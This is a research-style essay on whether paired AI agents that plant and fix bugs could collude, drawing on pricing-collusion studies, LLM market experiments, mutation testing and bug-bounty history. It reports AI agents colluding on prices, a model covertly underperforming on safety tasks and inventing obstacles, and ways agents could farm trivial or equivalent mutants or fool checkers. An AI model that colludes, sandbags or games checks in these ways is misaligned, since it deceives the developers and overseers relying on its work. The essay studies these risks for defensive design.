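The best-studied case of tacit coordination between learning programs is pricing. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated sellers that used Q-learning, as Qi's simulated principals did. In the main experiments, two sellers repeatedly chose from 15 prices. Each could see both prices from the previous period but could not send messages. They started with no knowledge of the market or collusion.

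Calvano and colleagues measured profit on a scale where 0% is the profit from normal competition and 100% is the profit two sellers would make by acting as a single monopoly. The programs usually ended between 70% and 90%. For example, if the sellers would earn 100 under competition and 150 as a monopoly, a result in that range means they earned between 135 and 145.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that a lower price would win customers. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested whether the sellers punished price cuts. Once prices settled, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller cut its price in response, and the two then returned to high prices over several periods. The punishment usually made the first cut unprofitable. The sellers had learned a strategy much like the one in the repeated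 prisoner's dilemma. As the theory of that game predicts, profits were lower when the programs put less weight on the future.

Other economists have questioned how much this shows. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, in a market that hardly changed, and a real seller would lose a lot of money while its program learned. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) found that prices stayed high when a program learned only from the price it had charged, but came close to the competitive level when it also worked out what other prices would have earned. *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) argues that apparently collusive prices can result from too little experimentation.

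The slow learning is less reassuring for red-blue pairs, because a simulated round takes only computing time and a developer may run a great many before releasing anything. Like the programs that kept prices high, GRPO learns only from attempts the agent made. However, it compares attempts at the same task, which still discourages deliberate failure.

### Language models in markets

Language models can reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 play each seller in a market like Calvano and colleagues'. The models received no further training, and each market ran for 300 periods. In each period, a model received prices and sales from up to 100 past periods, along with its own notes.

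Each model had instructions to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, but prices still rose above the competitive level. Prices were higher when the prompt included a warning not to undermine profitability than when it included a statement that lower prices usually increase sales. A business could plausibly write either prompt.

Fish and colleagues also looked for signs of punishment. A seller's price tended to rise and fall with its rival's previous price, which rewards high prices and punishes low ones. The models' written plans showed concern about starting a price war, and further tests suggested that this concern contributed to the high prices. GPT-4's training data presumably covered price wars, so it didn't have to learn the danger by trial and error. A coding model's training data may likewise cover how people have cheated on bug bounties.

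More recent experiments have found collusion between other models. *Institutional AI* (2026) placed language-model agents in a simulated market where each firm decides how much to produce and restricting output raises the price. With no enforcement, half of the 90 runs showed severe collusion. Adding a written ban on collusion to the agents' instructions made no reliable difference.

Models may also collude openly if they can talk. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes a simulated contest between vending machines run by agents that could email one another. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, persuaded its three competitors to join it in charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance.

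In all of these markets, the agents had a common interest in higher prices, which customers paid. Red-blue pairs have a comparable interest if they receive a flat fee for each bug, because the software's owner pays both agents. When the red agent gains from the blue agent's failures, the two have much less to gain by colluding. The pricing results therefore apply better to proposed payment schemes than to the self-play systems built so far.

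### Which conditions hold for red-blue pairs

The sellers in the pricing experiments kept the same partner, remembered earlier rounds, could see each other's actions, and could punish each other. All four conditions help sustain collusion, and red-blue pairs meet them to different degrees in training and in deployment. The comparison below is inferred from how the systems are built, and nobody appears to have tested it directly.

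| Condition | In training | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting partner | Usually, but the partner keeps changing as it learns | If the same pair looks after one project |
| Memory between rounds | Only what the weights retain, in most systems | If the agents keep notes or can read the project's history |
| Sight of the other's acts | Partial | Usually, through code, reports and test results |
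| A way to punish | Yes, but training seldom credits its later benefits | Yes, if the agents pursue a goal over many rounds |

Memory is the condition that training meets least well. Most of the systems described here start each attempt afresh, so an agent can't recall that its partner broke an arrangement in an earlier one. Training does change the agent's weights in response to its partner's behaviour, but this builds general tendencies over many attempts. A blue agent might adapt to a lenient red agent this way, but it would struggle to respond to a single betrayal as Calvano and colleagues' sellers did.

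Agents also differ in what they can see. A Code-A1 red agent reads the blue agent's program, so it could notice whether its partner had left an obvious fault. An injector in Self-play SWE-RL sees only a noisy solve rate, so it can't easily tell whether its partner failed deliberately or the bug was just hard.

Each agent can punish the other. A red agent can write stricter tests or harder bugs, and a blue agent can stop deliberately failing. But punishment usually benefits the punisher only later, when the partner behaves better, and training that scores each attempt separately doesn't reward that delayed benefit.

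Deployment reverses some of this. If a company assigns two agents to one codebase for a year, the commit history, bug reports and review comments record what each agent did, even if neither has a private memory. The agents can recognise each other by their account names, and either can make the other's work harder by rejecting fixes or filing difficult reports. In Cahyono's experiment, an agent with a memory kept accepting unverified work after its partner's memory was wiped, which suggests that stored notes can preserve a bad habit.

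Deployed agents usually have fixed weights, however, so a bug fee doesn't train them. They would pursue the fee only because of their instructions or a tendency left over from training. Fish and colleagues directly instructed their sellers to maximise profit. An agent that a company has only asked to fix bugs has less reason to seek fees, unless its developers tell it to maximise them.

Both sets of conditions would hold if a developer trained a pair of agents on long episodes, let them see the history of earlier rounds, and rewarded them at the end for their total across rounds. Training would then reinforce restraint in one round that led to gains in later ones. Developers might have good reason to choose this design, because maintaining software involves many connected changes. It would probably be the most informative setup in which to look for learned collusion.

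Agents don't need the threat of punishment to keep planting bugs for flat fees. A lack of memory would make it harder for them to learn to trade leniency, but a red agent could still report an obvious planted bug.

### Whether a model will fail on purpose

Several of the possible trades require the blue agent to fail at repairs it could make. Evidence from one model shows that such deliberate underperformance is possible. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. Staff saw it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles.

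OpenAI gave a model matched coding tasks, described as safety research in one version and as research to improve AI capabilities in the other. It completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

Here, one model held back without a partner rewarding it for doing so. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, which included tasks such as teaching models to evade monitors. A blue agent that deliberately failed in return for easier bugs would need a different motive and would have to coordinate with the red agent.

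The result still weakens the argument that reinforcement learning will prevent collusion by removing deliberate failure, since failed attempts earn less. GPT-6 Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. A developer who sees the blue agent's solve rate fall therefore can't assume that the bugs have become harder. Giving the same bugs to a separate model of similar ability would help to check this, as long as that model doesn't also tend to hold back.

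## Can the checks tell a real bug from a planted or worthless one?

A red agent can earn reward from a planted or worthless bug only if the checker accepts it. Software testers faced a related problem decades before AI agents did. They had too few real bugs to measure how good their tests were, so they began making bugs on purpose.

### Mutation testing

In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) observed that tests that uncover simple errors are often good at uncovering much more complex ones. They called this the coupling effect. If it holds, a tester can run tests on small artificial errors to get some idea of how well the tests would catch the bugs that matter.

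The tester runs the tests on mutants, which are copies of the program with one small change each. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants the tests kill.

This invented six-line function works out the fee for a late library book:

```
def late_fee(days, cap):
    fee = 2 * days
    if days > 7:
        fee = fee + 5
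    if fee > cap: return cap
    return fee
```

Suppose two tests both use a cap of 30. In the first, a book three days late should cost 6, and in the second, a book ten days late should cost 25. The tester makes three mutants.

| Change | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `fee + 5` becomes `fee - 5` | Ten days late costs 15 | Killed |
| `days > 7` becomes `days >= 7` | Seven days late costs 19, not 14 | Survives |
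| `fee > cap` becomes `fee >= cap` | None | Equivalent |

The second mutant survives because neither test tries a book exactly seven days late. A third test for that case would kill it. The last mutant also changes "greater than" to "at least", but here the comparison gives a different result only when the fee equals the cap, and then both versions return the same number. No input can distinguish the two versions, so testers call this an equivalent mutant.

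The two tests have a mutation score of one in three. Adding the third test raises it to two in three, and it can't go higher unless someone recognises the equivalent mutant and removes it from the count. No program can do this reliably for every mutant, because the general problem is undecidable, and doing it by hand is slow. Straubinger, Degenhart and Fraser (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants*, cite one study in which each mutant took 15 minutes to classify and another in which 1,230 mutants took six person-months.

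### How well mutants stand in for real bugs

Mutation testing also relies on an assumption about programmers. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) wanted a finite set of test inputs such that any program that passes them all is correct on every input, provided the program is not "pathological". The assumption is usually stated as the competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that people write nearly correct programs, so real bugs are small departures from correct code.

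An agent that plants bugs breaks this assumption. It could make the library charge the wrong fee only for books exactly 4,211 days late. A set of tests might kill every killable mutant of the original function and still miss this bug, because the mutants contain no such special case. A high mutation score is therefore evidence that the tests catch accidental bugs, but much weaker evidence that they catch bugs designed to escape them.

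The evidence is fairly good for accidental bugs. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) cites three studies of conventional software, published between 2014 and 2022, that found high rates of coupling between mutants and real bugs, but it describes the question as unsettled for deep-learning programs.

*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) describes two ways to judge whether mutants written by language models resemble real bugs. One is to see whether the tests that expose a real bug also kill the mutants. The other uses the Ochiai coefficient, which measures the overlap between the tests that fail on a mutant and those that fail on the real bug:

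Ochiai = shared failures / √(mutant's failures × real bug's failures)

If each bug causes four tests to fail and two of those tests are the same, the coefficient is 2/√16, or 0.5. Both measures compare a bug with a real one, so a checker can't use them on a new bug unlike any on record.

Mutants can also be easier to spot than real bugs. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 language models review hardware designs written in Verilog, without running them. Forty-two designs had both a version with a real bug, made by a model that had tried to write the design, and a version with a one-operator mutation. The reviewers missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the mutation in 9 of 504. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator stands out, whereas a model's own mistake sits in code that the model generated to look right. Because the reviewers only read the code, this doesn't directly show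 that tests would catch fewer real bugs. It does suggest that a blue agent could do well on injected bugs but be worse at catching the errors that models actually make.

### How agents could farm mutants

If a developer rewards the red agent for each mutant and the blue agent for each one its tests kill, both agents benefit from trivial mutants. In the library example, the red agent could change the 5 to 6, 7, 8 and so on, and the existing test for a ten-day delay would kill every version. The two tests originally killed one of the two killable mutants. With 98 of these near-duplicates added, they kill 99 of 100, although nobody has written a new test and the tests still miss the mistake at seven days.

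Rewarding the red agent only for mutants that survive discourages trivial mutants but encourages equivalent ones, which survive every test. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* treats equivalent mutants as rare enough to ignore once a program has removed duplicates and mutants that don't compile. That may be reasonable for a tool that isn't rewarded for its results, but an agent rewarded for each surviving mutant has an incentive to produce many equivalent ones.

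The developer also can't refuse to give rewards for mutants that survive the tests, because many of them may be real bugs. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) examined 65 mutants written by language models that even an extended set of tests had missed. Only 9 were equivalent to the original program, while 49 were serious bugs in unusual cases. In one task, a program had to count how often one string occurs in another, and no test used an empty string. Other mutants were ambiguous because the task itself was ambiguous. For example, a program that merges three dictionaries has no correct answer for repeated keys unless the specification says which value takes precedence.

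A bug can also be real and hard to find but not worth finding. Straubinger and colleagues describe a mutant that returned a different type of list with the same contents. Only a test that checked the list's type could detect it, and they doubted that detecting it was useful. Another hard-to-detect mutant accepted a double hyphen anywhere in the text instead of only at the start, and it exposed a mistake that could cause serious trouble. A checker that measures difficulty by counting failed attempts would score the two alike.

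### Code Defenders

These two mutants came from *CODE DEFENDERS* (Rojas and Fraser, 2016), a game that resembles a red-blue pair with human players. An attacker wrote mutants of a Java program, and a defender wrote tests to kill them. The attacker earned a point for each test a mutant survived, and the defender earned a point for each mutant a new test killed.

Rojas and Fraser handled equivalent mutants with an "equivalence duel". If the defender claimed that a mutant was equivalent, the attacker had to accept the claim or submit a test that killed the mutant, which earned the attacker a point. In the hard game, where the defender saw only which line had changed, an attacker who accepted the claim lost all the points from that mutant and the defender gained two. In the easy game, where the defender could see the change itself, an attacker who accepted kept the points and the defender gained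 one.

The easy rule therefore let both players score points from a worthless mutant. An attacker could submit an equivalent mutant, collect a point for each test it survived, and then concede the duel, which gave the defender a point too. This is an inference from the scoring table. Players had little reason to cooperate in this way, since only the higher score won, but that would not deter two agents that each maximised their own points. In the later version that Straubinger and colleagues studied, an attacker who lost a duel lost the mutant's points.

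#### What players did

Straubinger and colleagues analysed 18,223 mutants and 11,261 tests from five years of a university testing course. Tests killed 91% of the mutants. The researchers checked a sample of the rest by hand and estimated that 5.75% of all the mutants were equivalent. They also tried a tool that compiles and simplifies the original program and the mutant, then compares the results. It caught 41.5% of the equivalent mutants.

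Straubinger and colleagues suspect that some players made equivalent mutants on purpose, because a defender in the hard game couldn't see how trivial the change was. They added zero to a number, for instance, or changed "greater than" to "at least" in a function that returned the larger of two values.

Better evidence comes from the games on two of the ten programs, in which attackers had to state whether they meant each mutant to be equivalent. They labelled 64% of the equivalent mutants in one program and 54% in the other as intentional. Being asked may have given players the idea of creating equivalent mutants deliberately, since these two programs had the highest shares of them, at about 13%.

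The duels were a poor way to establish whether a mutant was equivalent. Attackers accepted 1,000 claims of equivalence, but in 658 cases the mutant was a real fault that some test could have exposed. Straubinger and colleagues suggest that attackers either couldn't recognise equivalence or wanted to end the duel quickly, because they couldn't submit new mutants until it was over. A concession therefore proves very little, unlike a test that kills the mutant, which settles the duel conclusively. Two colluding agents could also trade concessions.

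The game's software also removes the spaces from each new mutant and rejects it if the result matches an earlier one, partly to stop players from farming points with copies. This catches exact copies but not the near-duplicates in the library example. Attackers also couldn't add new branches, which prevented faults that appear only for one arbitrary input, like the 4,211-day fee.

In a version of the game where everyone both attacks and defends, players can't score by detecting their own mutants. According to a University of Washington course page, another player can still detect the mutant by submitting the same test. The rule stops a player from planting and finding a bug alone, but the player could tell a friend which test to write. Straubinger and colleagues report no such deals, although they weren't looking for them.

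### Mutation testing at Meta and in training

Meta has used mutants in a way that gives nobody a reason to mass-produce them for reward. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper et al., 2025) describes ACH, a system that looks for gaps in the company's tests for privacy faults. One agent writes a mutant containing a fault similar to a past privacy bug. If the existing tests miss it, a second agent judges whether the mutant is equivalent to the original code, and a third writes a test to catch it. All three agents use Llama 3.1 70B, and the system doesn't train the model.

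ACH processed 10,795 classes, or units of program code, and produced 9,095 mutants that the existing tests missed. A quarter of these were trivially equivalent to the original code, whereas rule-based tools usually produce 10% to 15% equivalent mutants in total. The second agent's filtering left 4,660 mutants, which led to 571 new tests. A fee for every mutant that the existing tests missed would have paid for about 16 mutants per new test.

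The second agent was correct for 79% of the mutants it called equivalent, but it found only 47% of all equivalent mutants. Simple preprocessing raised these figures to 95% and 96%. Foster and colleagues consider equivalent mutants a minor problem for ACH because its purpose is to produce tests. A new test must pass on the original code and catch a fault that no existing test catches, and an equivalent mutant can never lead to such a test.

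Engineers then reviewed the tests as they would any other change. In trials at Messenger and WhatsApp, they accepted 73% and judged 36% to be relevant to privacy. Many accepted tests were therefore useful for some other reason, which an automatic check for privacy faults would have missed. Of the 571 tests, 277 covered no new lines of code, so a check based on coverage alone would have discarded them.

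Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use mutants to reward a test-writing model during training. Their system, MIST-RL, uses GRPO and rewards each test for what it adds to the mutation score, penalising redundancy. Suppose the first test kills six of ten mutants and the second kills those six and one more. Rewarding the total would give the second test 7, while rewarding the addition gives it 1. The model therefore gains nothing by repeating tests, but it could still gain from repeated mutants if its partner supplied them, since a hundred slightly different mutants would still count as a hundred.

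Running every test on every mutant takes a lot of compute, so Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *RM-RF*, trained a model to predict from the code alone whether a new test will run, cover more code and kill more mutants. Its average F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into one number with a maximum of 1, was 0.69. If these predictions were used as a training reward, tests that kill no mutants could still score well. Occasionally running the tests would catch some of them.

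### What Self-play SWE-RL's checks prove

Self-play SWE-RL has one of the more thorough sets of checks for injected bugs. Along with the bug and the weakened tests, the injector submits a list of test files, a script that runs them and a program that reads the results. Wei and colleagues run seven checks on this package before the blue agent sees it.

| Check | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Test files | They exist in the original project and include every test file the injector weakened |
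| Results reader | It reliably turns the output into a pass or fail for each test |
| Test script | Enough tests pass on the original code |
| Scope | The bug changes at least a minimum number of files |
| Bug | Enough tests that used to pass now fail |
| Weakened tests | Some failing tests pass again once the injector weakens them |
| Inverse mutation testing | Every changed file contributes to the bug |

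Inverse mutation testing starts with broken code and repairs one file at a time, whereas ordinary mutation testing breaks working code to see whether the tests fail. Suppose an injector has changed three files and four tests fail. The checker restores the first file, leaves the other two broken and runs the original tests. If at least one of the four now passes, the first file contributed to the bug. The checker then breaks that file again and repeats the process for the second and the third. If restoring a file makes no failing test pass, the checker rejects the whole package.

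This check stops an injector from meeting the minimum number of files by adding harmless edits to files unrelated to the bug. But it works on whole files, so a file with one harmful line and fifty pointless edits still passes, because restoring the file repairs the harmful line. Three unrelated bugs in three files also pass if each breaks a test of its own, so an injector can bundle simple bugs to make one hard task.

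The check can also reject real bugs. If two files each contain a fault that breaks the same test on its own, restoring only one file leaves the test failing. Unless another test separates the two faults, the check will treat both files as irrelevant.

Together, the checks prove that the code worked by the standard of the chosen tests, that the change broke it, and that each changed file contributed to the failure. They don't test whether a programmer would make such a mistake or whether fixing it teaches anything. When the injector had little guidance, it made trivial one-line edits, which could pass if the settings allowed bugs that small. A function that returns a wrong answer at random could also pass, because restoring its file would make the failing tests pass again.

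Some of the injector's bugs are arguably more natural than others because of how it makes them. Undoing a past change to the project can bring back a mistake that a programmer once made and fixed, and the failed repairs that become new bugs are a model's own errors. The checks don't test whether a bug is natural, so a contrived one would pass just as easily.

### When a failing test doesn't reveal a bug

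All these checks depend on the tests being correct. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* gives an example of how they can be wrong, using a function that must return a sorted copy of a list without changing the original. If the expected results come from a faulty program that also rearranges the original, the tests will treat that fault as correct behavior. If a test requires a particular order for items that rank equally, it will reject a correct program, because the specification doesn't require that order. A red agent that chooses its own expected results could use such a test to report a bug that doesn't exist.

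The survey adds that it can be hard to tell where a test's expected result came from. A description that a model generates from buggy code still carries the bug, even if the test-writer never sees the code. A red agent and a blue agent that both rely on this description would agree on the wrong result.

Even careful testing produces false bugs. Mahmud found that 6 of 120 supposedly buggy hardware designs had no logic error. They failed because of quirks in the simulator, such as how it handled a programmed delay or the first instant of a run. These six accounted for half of the bugs that the reviewing models appeared to miss, but the models had correctly said that the designs were fine.

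A developer might ask another model to filter out worthless reports. In Mahmud's main comparison, most of the reviewers' errors were the kind that would help a dishonest red agent. They rejected correct designs 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. The share of correct designs rejected ranged from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8% for GPT-4.1. If a reviewer like GPT-4.1 had to confirm each report, a red agent could report bugs in randomly chosen correct code and be approved more than half the time.

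Despite those figures, when the reviewers correctly called a design buggy, 94% of their explanations named the real defect. A checker that requires a specific explanation and then tests it would be harder to fool than one that accepts a verdict alone.

### Who put the bug there

A test fails in the same way whether a programmer introduced the bug by accident or the blue agent planted it, so telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the test.

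Version history is one source of evidence, since most projects use a program such as Git to record each change, its date and the account that made it. An investigator can run the failing test on older versions to find the first one that fails. If they test the middle version and discard half of the history each time, they need about 10 runs for 1,000 changes. In the login-page example, the search would show that the blue agent's last repair removed the input check.

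That identifies the change but not the reason for it. The blue agent may have removed the check by accident or on purpose, and a single case looks the same either way. The account name may also mislead if several agents share it or if one of them can rewrite the history. Sometimes the change that makes a test fail doesn't contain the mistake, because the fault can lie in old code that nothing used until a later, correct change called it.

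Self-play SWE-RL deletes the project's history before the bug-fixing agent starts work, so that the agent can't look up the original code and copy it. The checker keeps its own record of the original. A separate record would also suit a pair that maintains real software, since a project's history is better evidence if the agents can't alter it.

A frozen snapshot is a simpler safeguard. The owner saves a copy of the code before the agents get access and later runs each reported exploit on it. If the exploit works on the saved copy, the agents didn't create the bug. If it fails, the bug may be new, or the exploit may depend on a feature added later. The snapshot can't show which agent was responsible. It also doesn't protect against trading easy bugs, because those bugs are old and genuine.

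*BountyBench* (2025), a benchmark built from vulnerabilities for which companies or projects had paid rewards, checks whether an agent's finding matches a known bug. It runs the agent's exploit on a frozen vulnerable version of the software, then on the same version with the known fix applied. If the exploit works before the fix and fails after it, the agent has found that bug. A bug that the agent planted would not match, because the fix for the known bug would not remove it.

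Matching reported bugs against a list of known ones can go wrong if a broad fix blocks an exploit for a different bug. The larger problem is that a genuine bug missing from the list earns no credit. That can be acceptable in a benchmark or in a competition like the AI Cyber Challenge, where the organisers had inserted most of the bugs. The owner of a real project wants the agents to find bugs that nobody knows about, so there is no complete list to match them against.

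## What happened where people were paid for finding and fixing bugs

Companies have long paid people to find and fix bugs, so we have some record of how people respond to the incentives that a red-blue pair would face. A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws, and an internal bug bonus pays staff. The obvious worry is that people will write the bugs themselves. In a 1995 *Dilbert* comic strip, a boss offers his engineers a bonus for every bug they fix, and one of them decides to earn a new minivan by writing bugs to fix. The strip is not evidence that anyone has actually done this.

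### Planting bugs for pay

The closest human parallel to paying both agents a flat fee comes from *The Defect Black Market*, Alex Papadimoulis's 2008 column in Visual Studio Magazine. It tells the story of Damon, a developer at a Californian warehousing company. The company's technology chief offered the tester and the programmer $10 each for every bug that one found and the other fixed. On the first day each person earned an extra $30 to $40, and on the second about $50. By the fourth day the testers could find only a handful of bugs.

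At lunch that day, almost all the developers paired off with testers. In the afternoon they released new code with small mistakes, which the testers found immediately, and by evening people had earned an average of $120. A tester later told Damon that leaving one address check incomplete would make at least eight test cases fail. Each failure counted as a bug, so writing "Or" instead of "And" would earn each of them $80. Damon was still hesitating when the company cancelled the bonus, about a week after introducing it.

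The tester and the developer cooperated in this scheme. An honest tester would probably have found the planted bugs anyway, but a dishonest one could tell the developer which mistake would break the most tests. The bonuses rewarded failing tests instead of underlying faults. Build It, Break It, Fix It avoided this problem by counting several failing tests as one bug if a single repair fixed them all.

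The story is weak evidence because Papadimoulis collected such tales from readers, the magazine paid $100 for each one it printed, and the column doesn't name the company. It fits the prediction from the fee formula, except that the staff began planting bugs only when real ones ran short, although planting would have paid better from the first day. A reader of The Daily WTF, a website Papadimoulis publishes, suggested offering the bonus only when more than about 50 issues were outstanding and withdrawing it when none remained. The bonus would then go toward fixing old bugs, but staff could still plant new ones to bring the offer back.

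A better-documented case involved one man, David Tinley, a contractor who built spreadsheets that a Siemens office in Pennsylvania used to manage orders for electrical equipment. From about 2014 to May 2016, he put logic bombs in them, hidden instructions that make a program fail after a certain date. Siemens couldn't find the cause and kept calling him in to fix the failures. According to The Next Web (2019), he fixed them by postponing the date of the next failure. A federal judge sentenced him to six months in prison and fined him $7,500 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers*, 2019).

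Tinley could carry out his scheme without a partner because Siemens paid him to repair his own code and nobody else could look inside it. SecurityWeek reports that the scheme came to light when he was out of town and had to give Siemens staff the password. If Siemens had sometimes given the repairs to someone else, it would probably have discovered the logic bombs sooner.

Neither case involved an insider planting a security flaw and an outsider collecting the payment for reporting it, the scenario that would be most directly relevant to red-blue pairs and bounties.

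### An insider who resold other people's reports

HackerOne runs bug bounties for other organisations, and its staff check the incoming reports. In 2022 it discovered that one of these employees had been copying researchers' reports and resubmitting the bugs to the same customers. Vice explains that the job gave the employee everything needed to do this under a pseudonym.

The employee had access to the reports from 4 April to 23 June. On 22 June, according to The Stack, a customer told HackerOne about a suspicious disclosure that had arrived outside the platform. It looked like a collision, a common event in which two researchers find the same flaw independently, but the customer doubted that it was one and gave detailed reasons. The sender, who went by "rzlr", had also used intimidating language.

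HackerOne first considered whether someone had broken into its systems or a misconfiguration had exposed the reports. The data soon suggested an insider, according to Dark Reading's *HackerOne Employee Fired for Stealing and Selling Bug Reports for Personal Gain*. Access logs led the company to one employee, and Malwarebytes' *HackerOne insider fired for trying to claim other people's bounties* (2022) reports that payments to the pseudonymous account benefited the same person. HackerOne cut off the employee's access in under 24 hours and completed the dismissal on 30 June. It notified seven customers and said it had strengthened its defences. Slashdot's *How Bug Bounty Platform HackerOne Handled Its Own 'Internal Threat' Actor* quotes the company as still deciding whether to refer the case for prosecution.

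The employee cheated alone, and the bugs were real. The scheme worked because a customer who receives a valid report can't see how the sender learned of the bug. A red agent that could read other agents' reports before the checker had processed them could do the same without a blue agent's help.

### Paying finders but not fixers

Bounties usually pay only the person who finds the bug, so they test only half of the red-blue arrangement. An oral history by Decipher recounts a debate about this at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Some people asked why Mozilla should pay volunteers for finding security flaws when it paid nothing to volunteers who fixed bugs or added features. One answer was that a black market for security flaws already existed, while hardly anyone paid for unsolicited fixes.

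Some schemes have included people who fix bugs as well as those who find them. *A Market-Based Approach to Software Evolution*, by Bacon, Chen and colleagues, proposes a market in which groups of users bid for features and fixes, and developers, testers and bug reporters all take part. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies supported from 2012, paid 80% of its money for finding flaws and 20% for fixing them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

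The curl project, which makes a widely used open-source program for transferring data over networks, was one of those that received this money. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes that the project earned money for every flaw the fund paid for. In principle, a curl maintainer could have planted a flaw for a friend to report, and both the friend and the project would have gained. Maintainers also had a small incentive to accept doubtful reports.

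There is no sign that they did either. Of the first 477 reports, the maintainers confirmed 73 as security vulnerabilities and 92 as ordinary bugs, and they rejected 311 as neither. They sometimes insisted on a lower severity than the reporter wanted, which meant a smaller payment. But the incentive to cheat was weak. Researchers had earned $84,260 by then, so at a ratio of four to one the project's share would have been at most about $21,000 over five and a half years. By cheating, the maintainers would have risked the reputation of software on which some of them built their careers.

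### curl and the flood of AI-written reports

The curl project ended its bug bounty because of a problem caused by reporters acting alone. It had begun paying in April 2019, typically about $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one. In 2025 it received a growing number of incorrect reports, many of them evidently produced by AI models. The share of reports that the maintainers could confirm as vulnerabilities fell from about 15% to less than 5%.

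Senders lost almost nothing by submitting a wrong report. At a 5% success rate and the earlier average reward of $1,220, each report would have earned its sender about $61 on average. Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four members of curl's security team for at least half an hour each, and sometimes for as long as three hours. At one confirmed flaw in twenty reports, the team would have spent at least 30 hours of work per flaw. Obvious rubbish had once taken only a few minutes to dismiss, but AI models could produce long, plausible reports that took much longer to disprove.

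HackerOne lowers a user's reputation score when a project rejects a report, but a new user loses little and can open another account. Stenberg considered charging a fee for each report but decided against it, because international payments are complicated and a fee would deter some people with genuine findings. curl's bounty ended on 31 January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. According to a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the bounty gave people too strong an incentive to invent problems.

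Later events make that explanation less certain. The project returned to HackerOne in March 2026, still without offering payment. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) states that false reports had stopped being a problem but that the number of reports had doubled.

| Period | Bounty | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | Yes | About 6 a month | 15.4% |
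| 2025 | Yes | About 2 a week | Under 5% |
| March and April 2026 | No | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

The end of payments may not explain the better reports, because curl had also paid during the earlier period when 15% were valid. Other open-source projects with bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, saw no comparable rise in volume in 2025. When someone asked on social media what curl had changed in March, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that the project had changed nothing but the tools had changed. Better AI models could explain the improvement even if ending payments had no effect.

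People also kept reporting bugs without a fee. By October 2026, when Stenberg wrote *ignore the slop*, curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all involving some use of AI. In *Daniel's week*, his newsletter of 24 October 2026, he described a period with about ten new reports a day. The reports were mostly accurate, which made the workload harder to avoid. From 26 October, curl asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly so that others could help assess and fix them, as Stenberg announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026).

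Exaggeration can also occur without payment. In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a free service that searches open-source projects for security flaws, sent curl a batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others weren't bugs, and the suggested patch for the last would have created the flaw it was meant to fix. Stenberg considered the batch high in quality overall. A red agent paid a fixed fee for every claimed vulnerability would have earned nine times as much from this batch as one paid only for confirmed vulnerabilities, even if it had no intention to deceive.

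### How other programmes responded

Several other programmes cut or restructured their payments during 2026. In March, Google tightened the rules for its open-source bounty after a surge of AI-generated reports. Some described impossible ways to trigger a bug, and others identified real mistakes in code that never runs. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reports that Google began requiring stronger proof, such as a reproduction in its automated testing service or a patch the project had merged.

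Stronger proof didn't solve the problem. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities under this programme (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Google said the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid and promised an update in early 2027.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, kept its bounty but changed what it pays for. In a blog post, it asked for a working demonstration of each attack. It also replaced cash with merchandise for reports of low-risk bugs that led to a fix. In July, GitHub (2026) introduced an invitation-only second tier of payments.

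| Severity | Public programme | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub's public bug bounty rates are at most half of what they were, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Newcomers can submit up to four reports before they have a track record. A researcher qualifies for the higher tier with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low.

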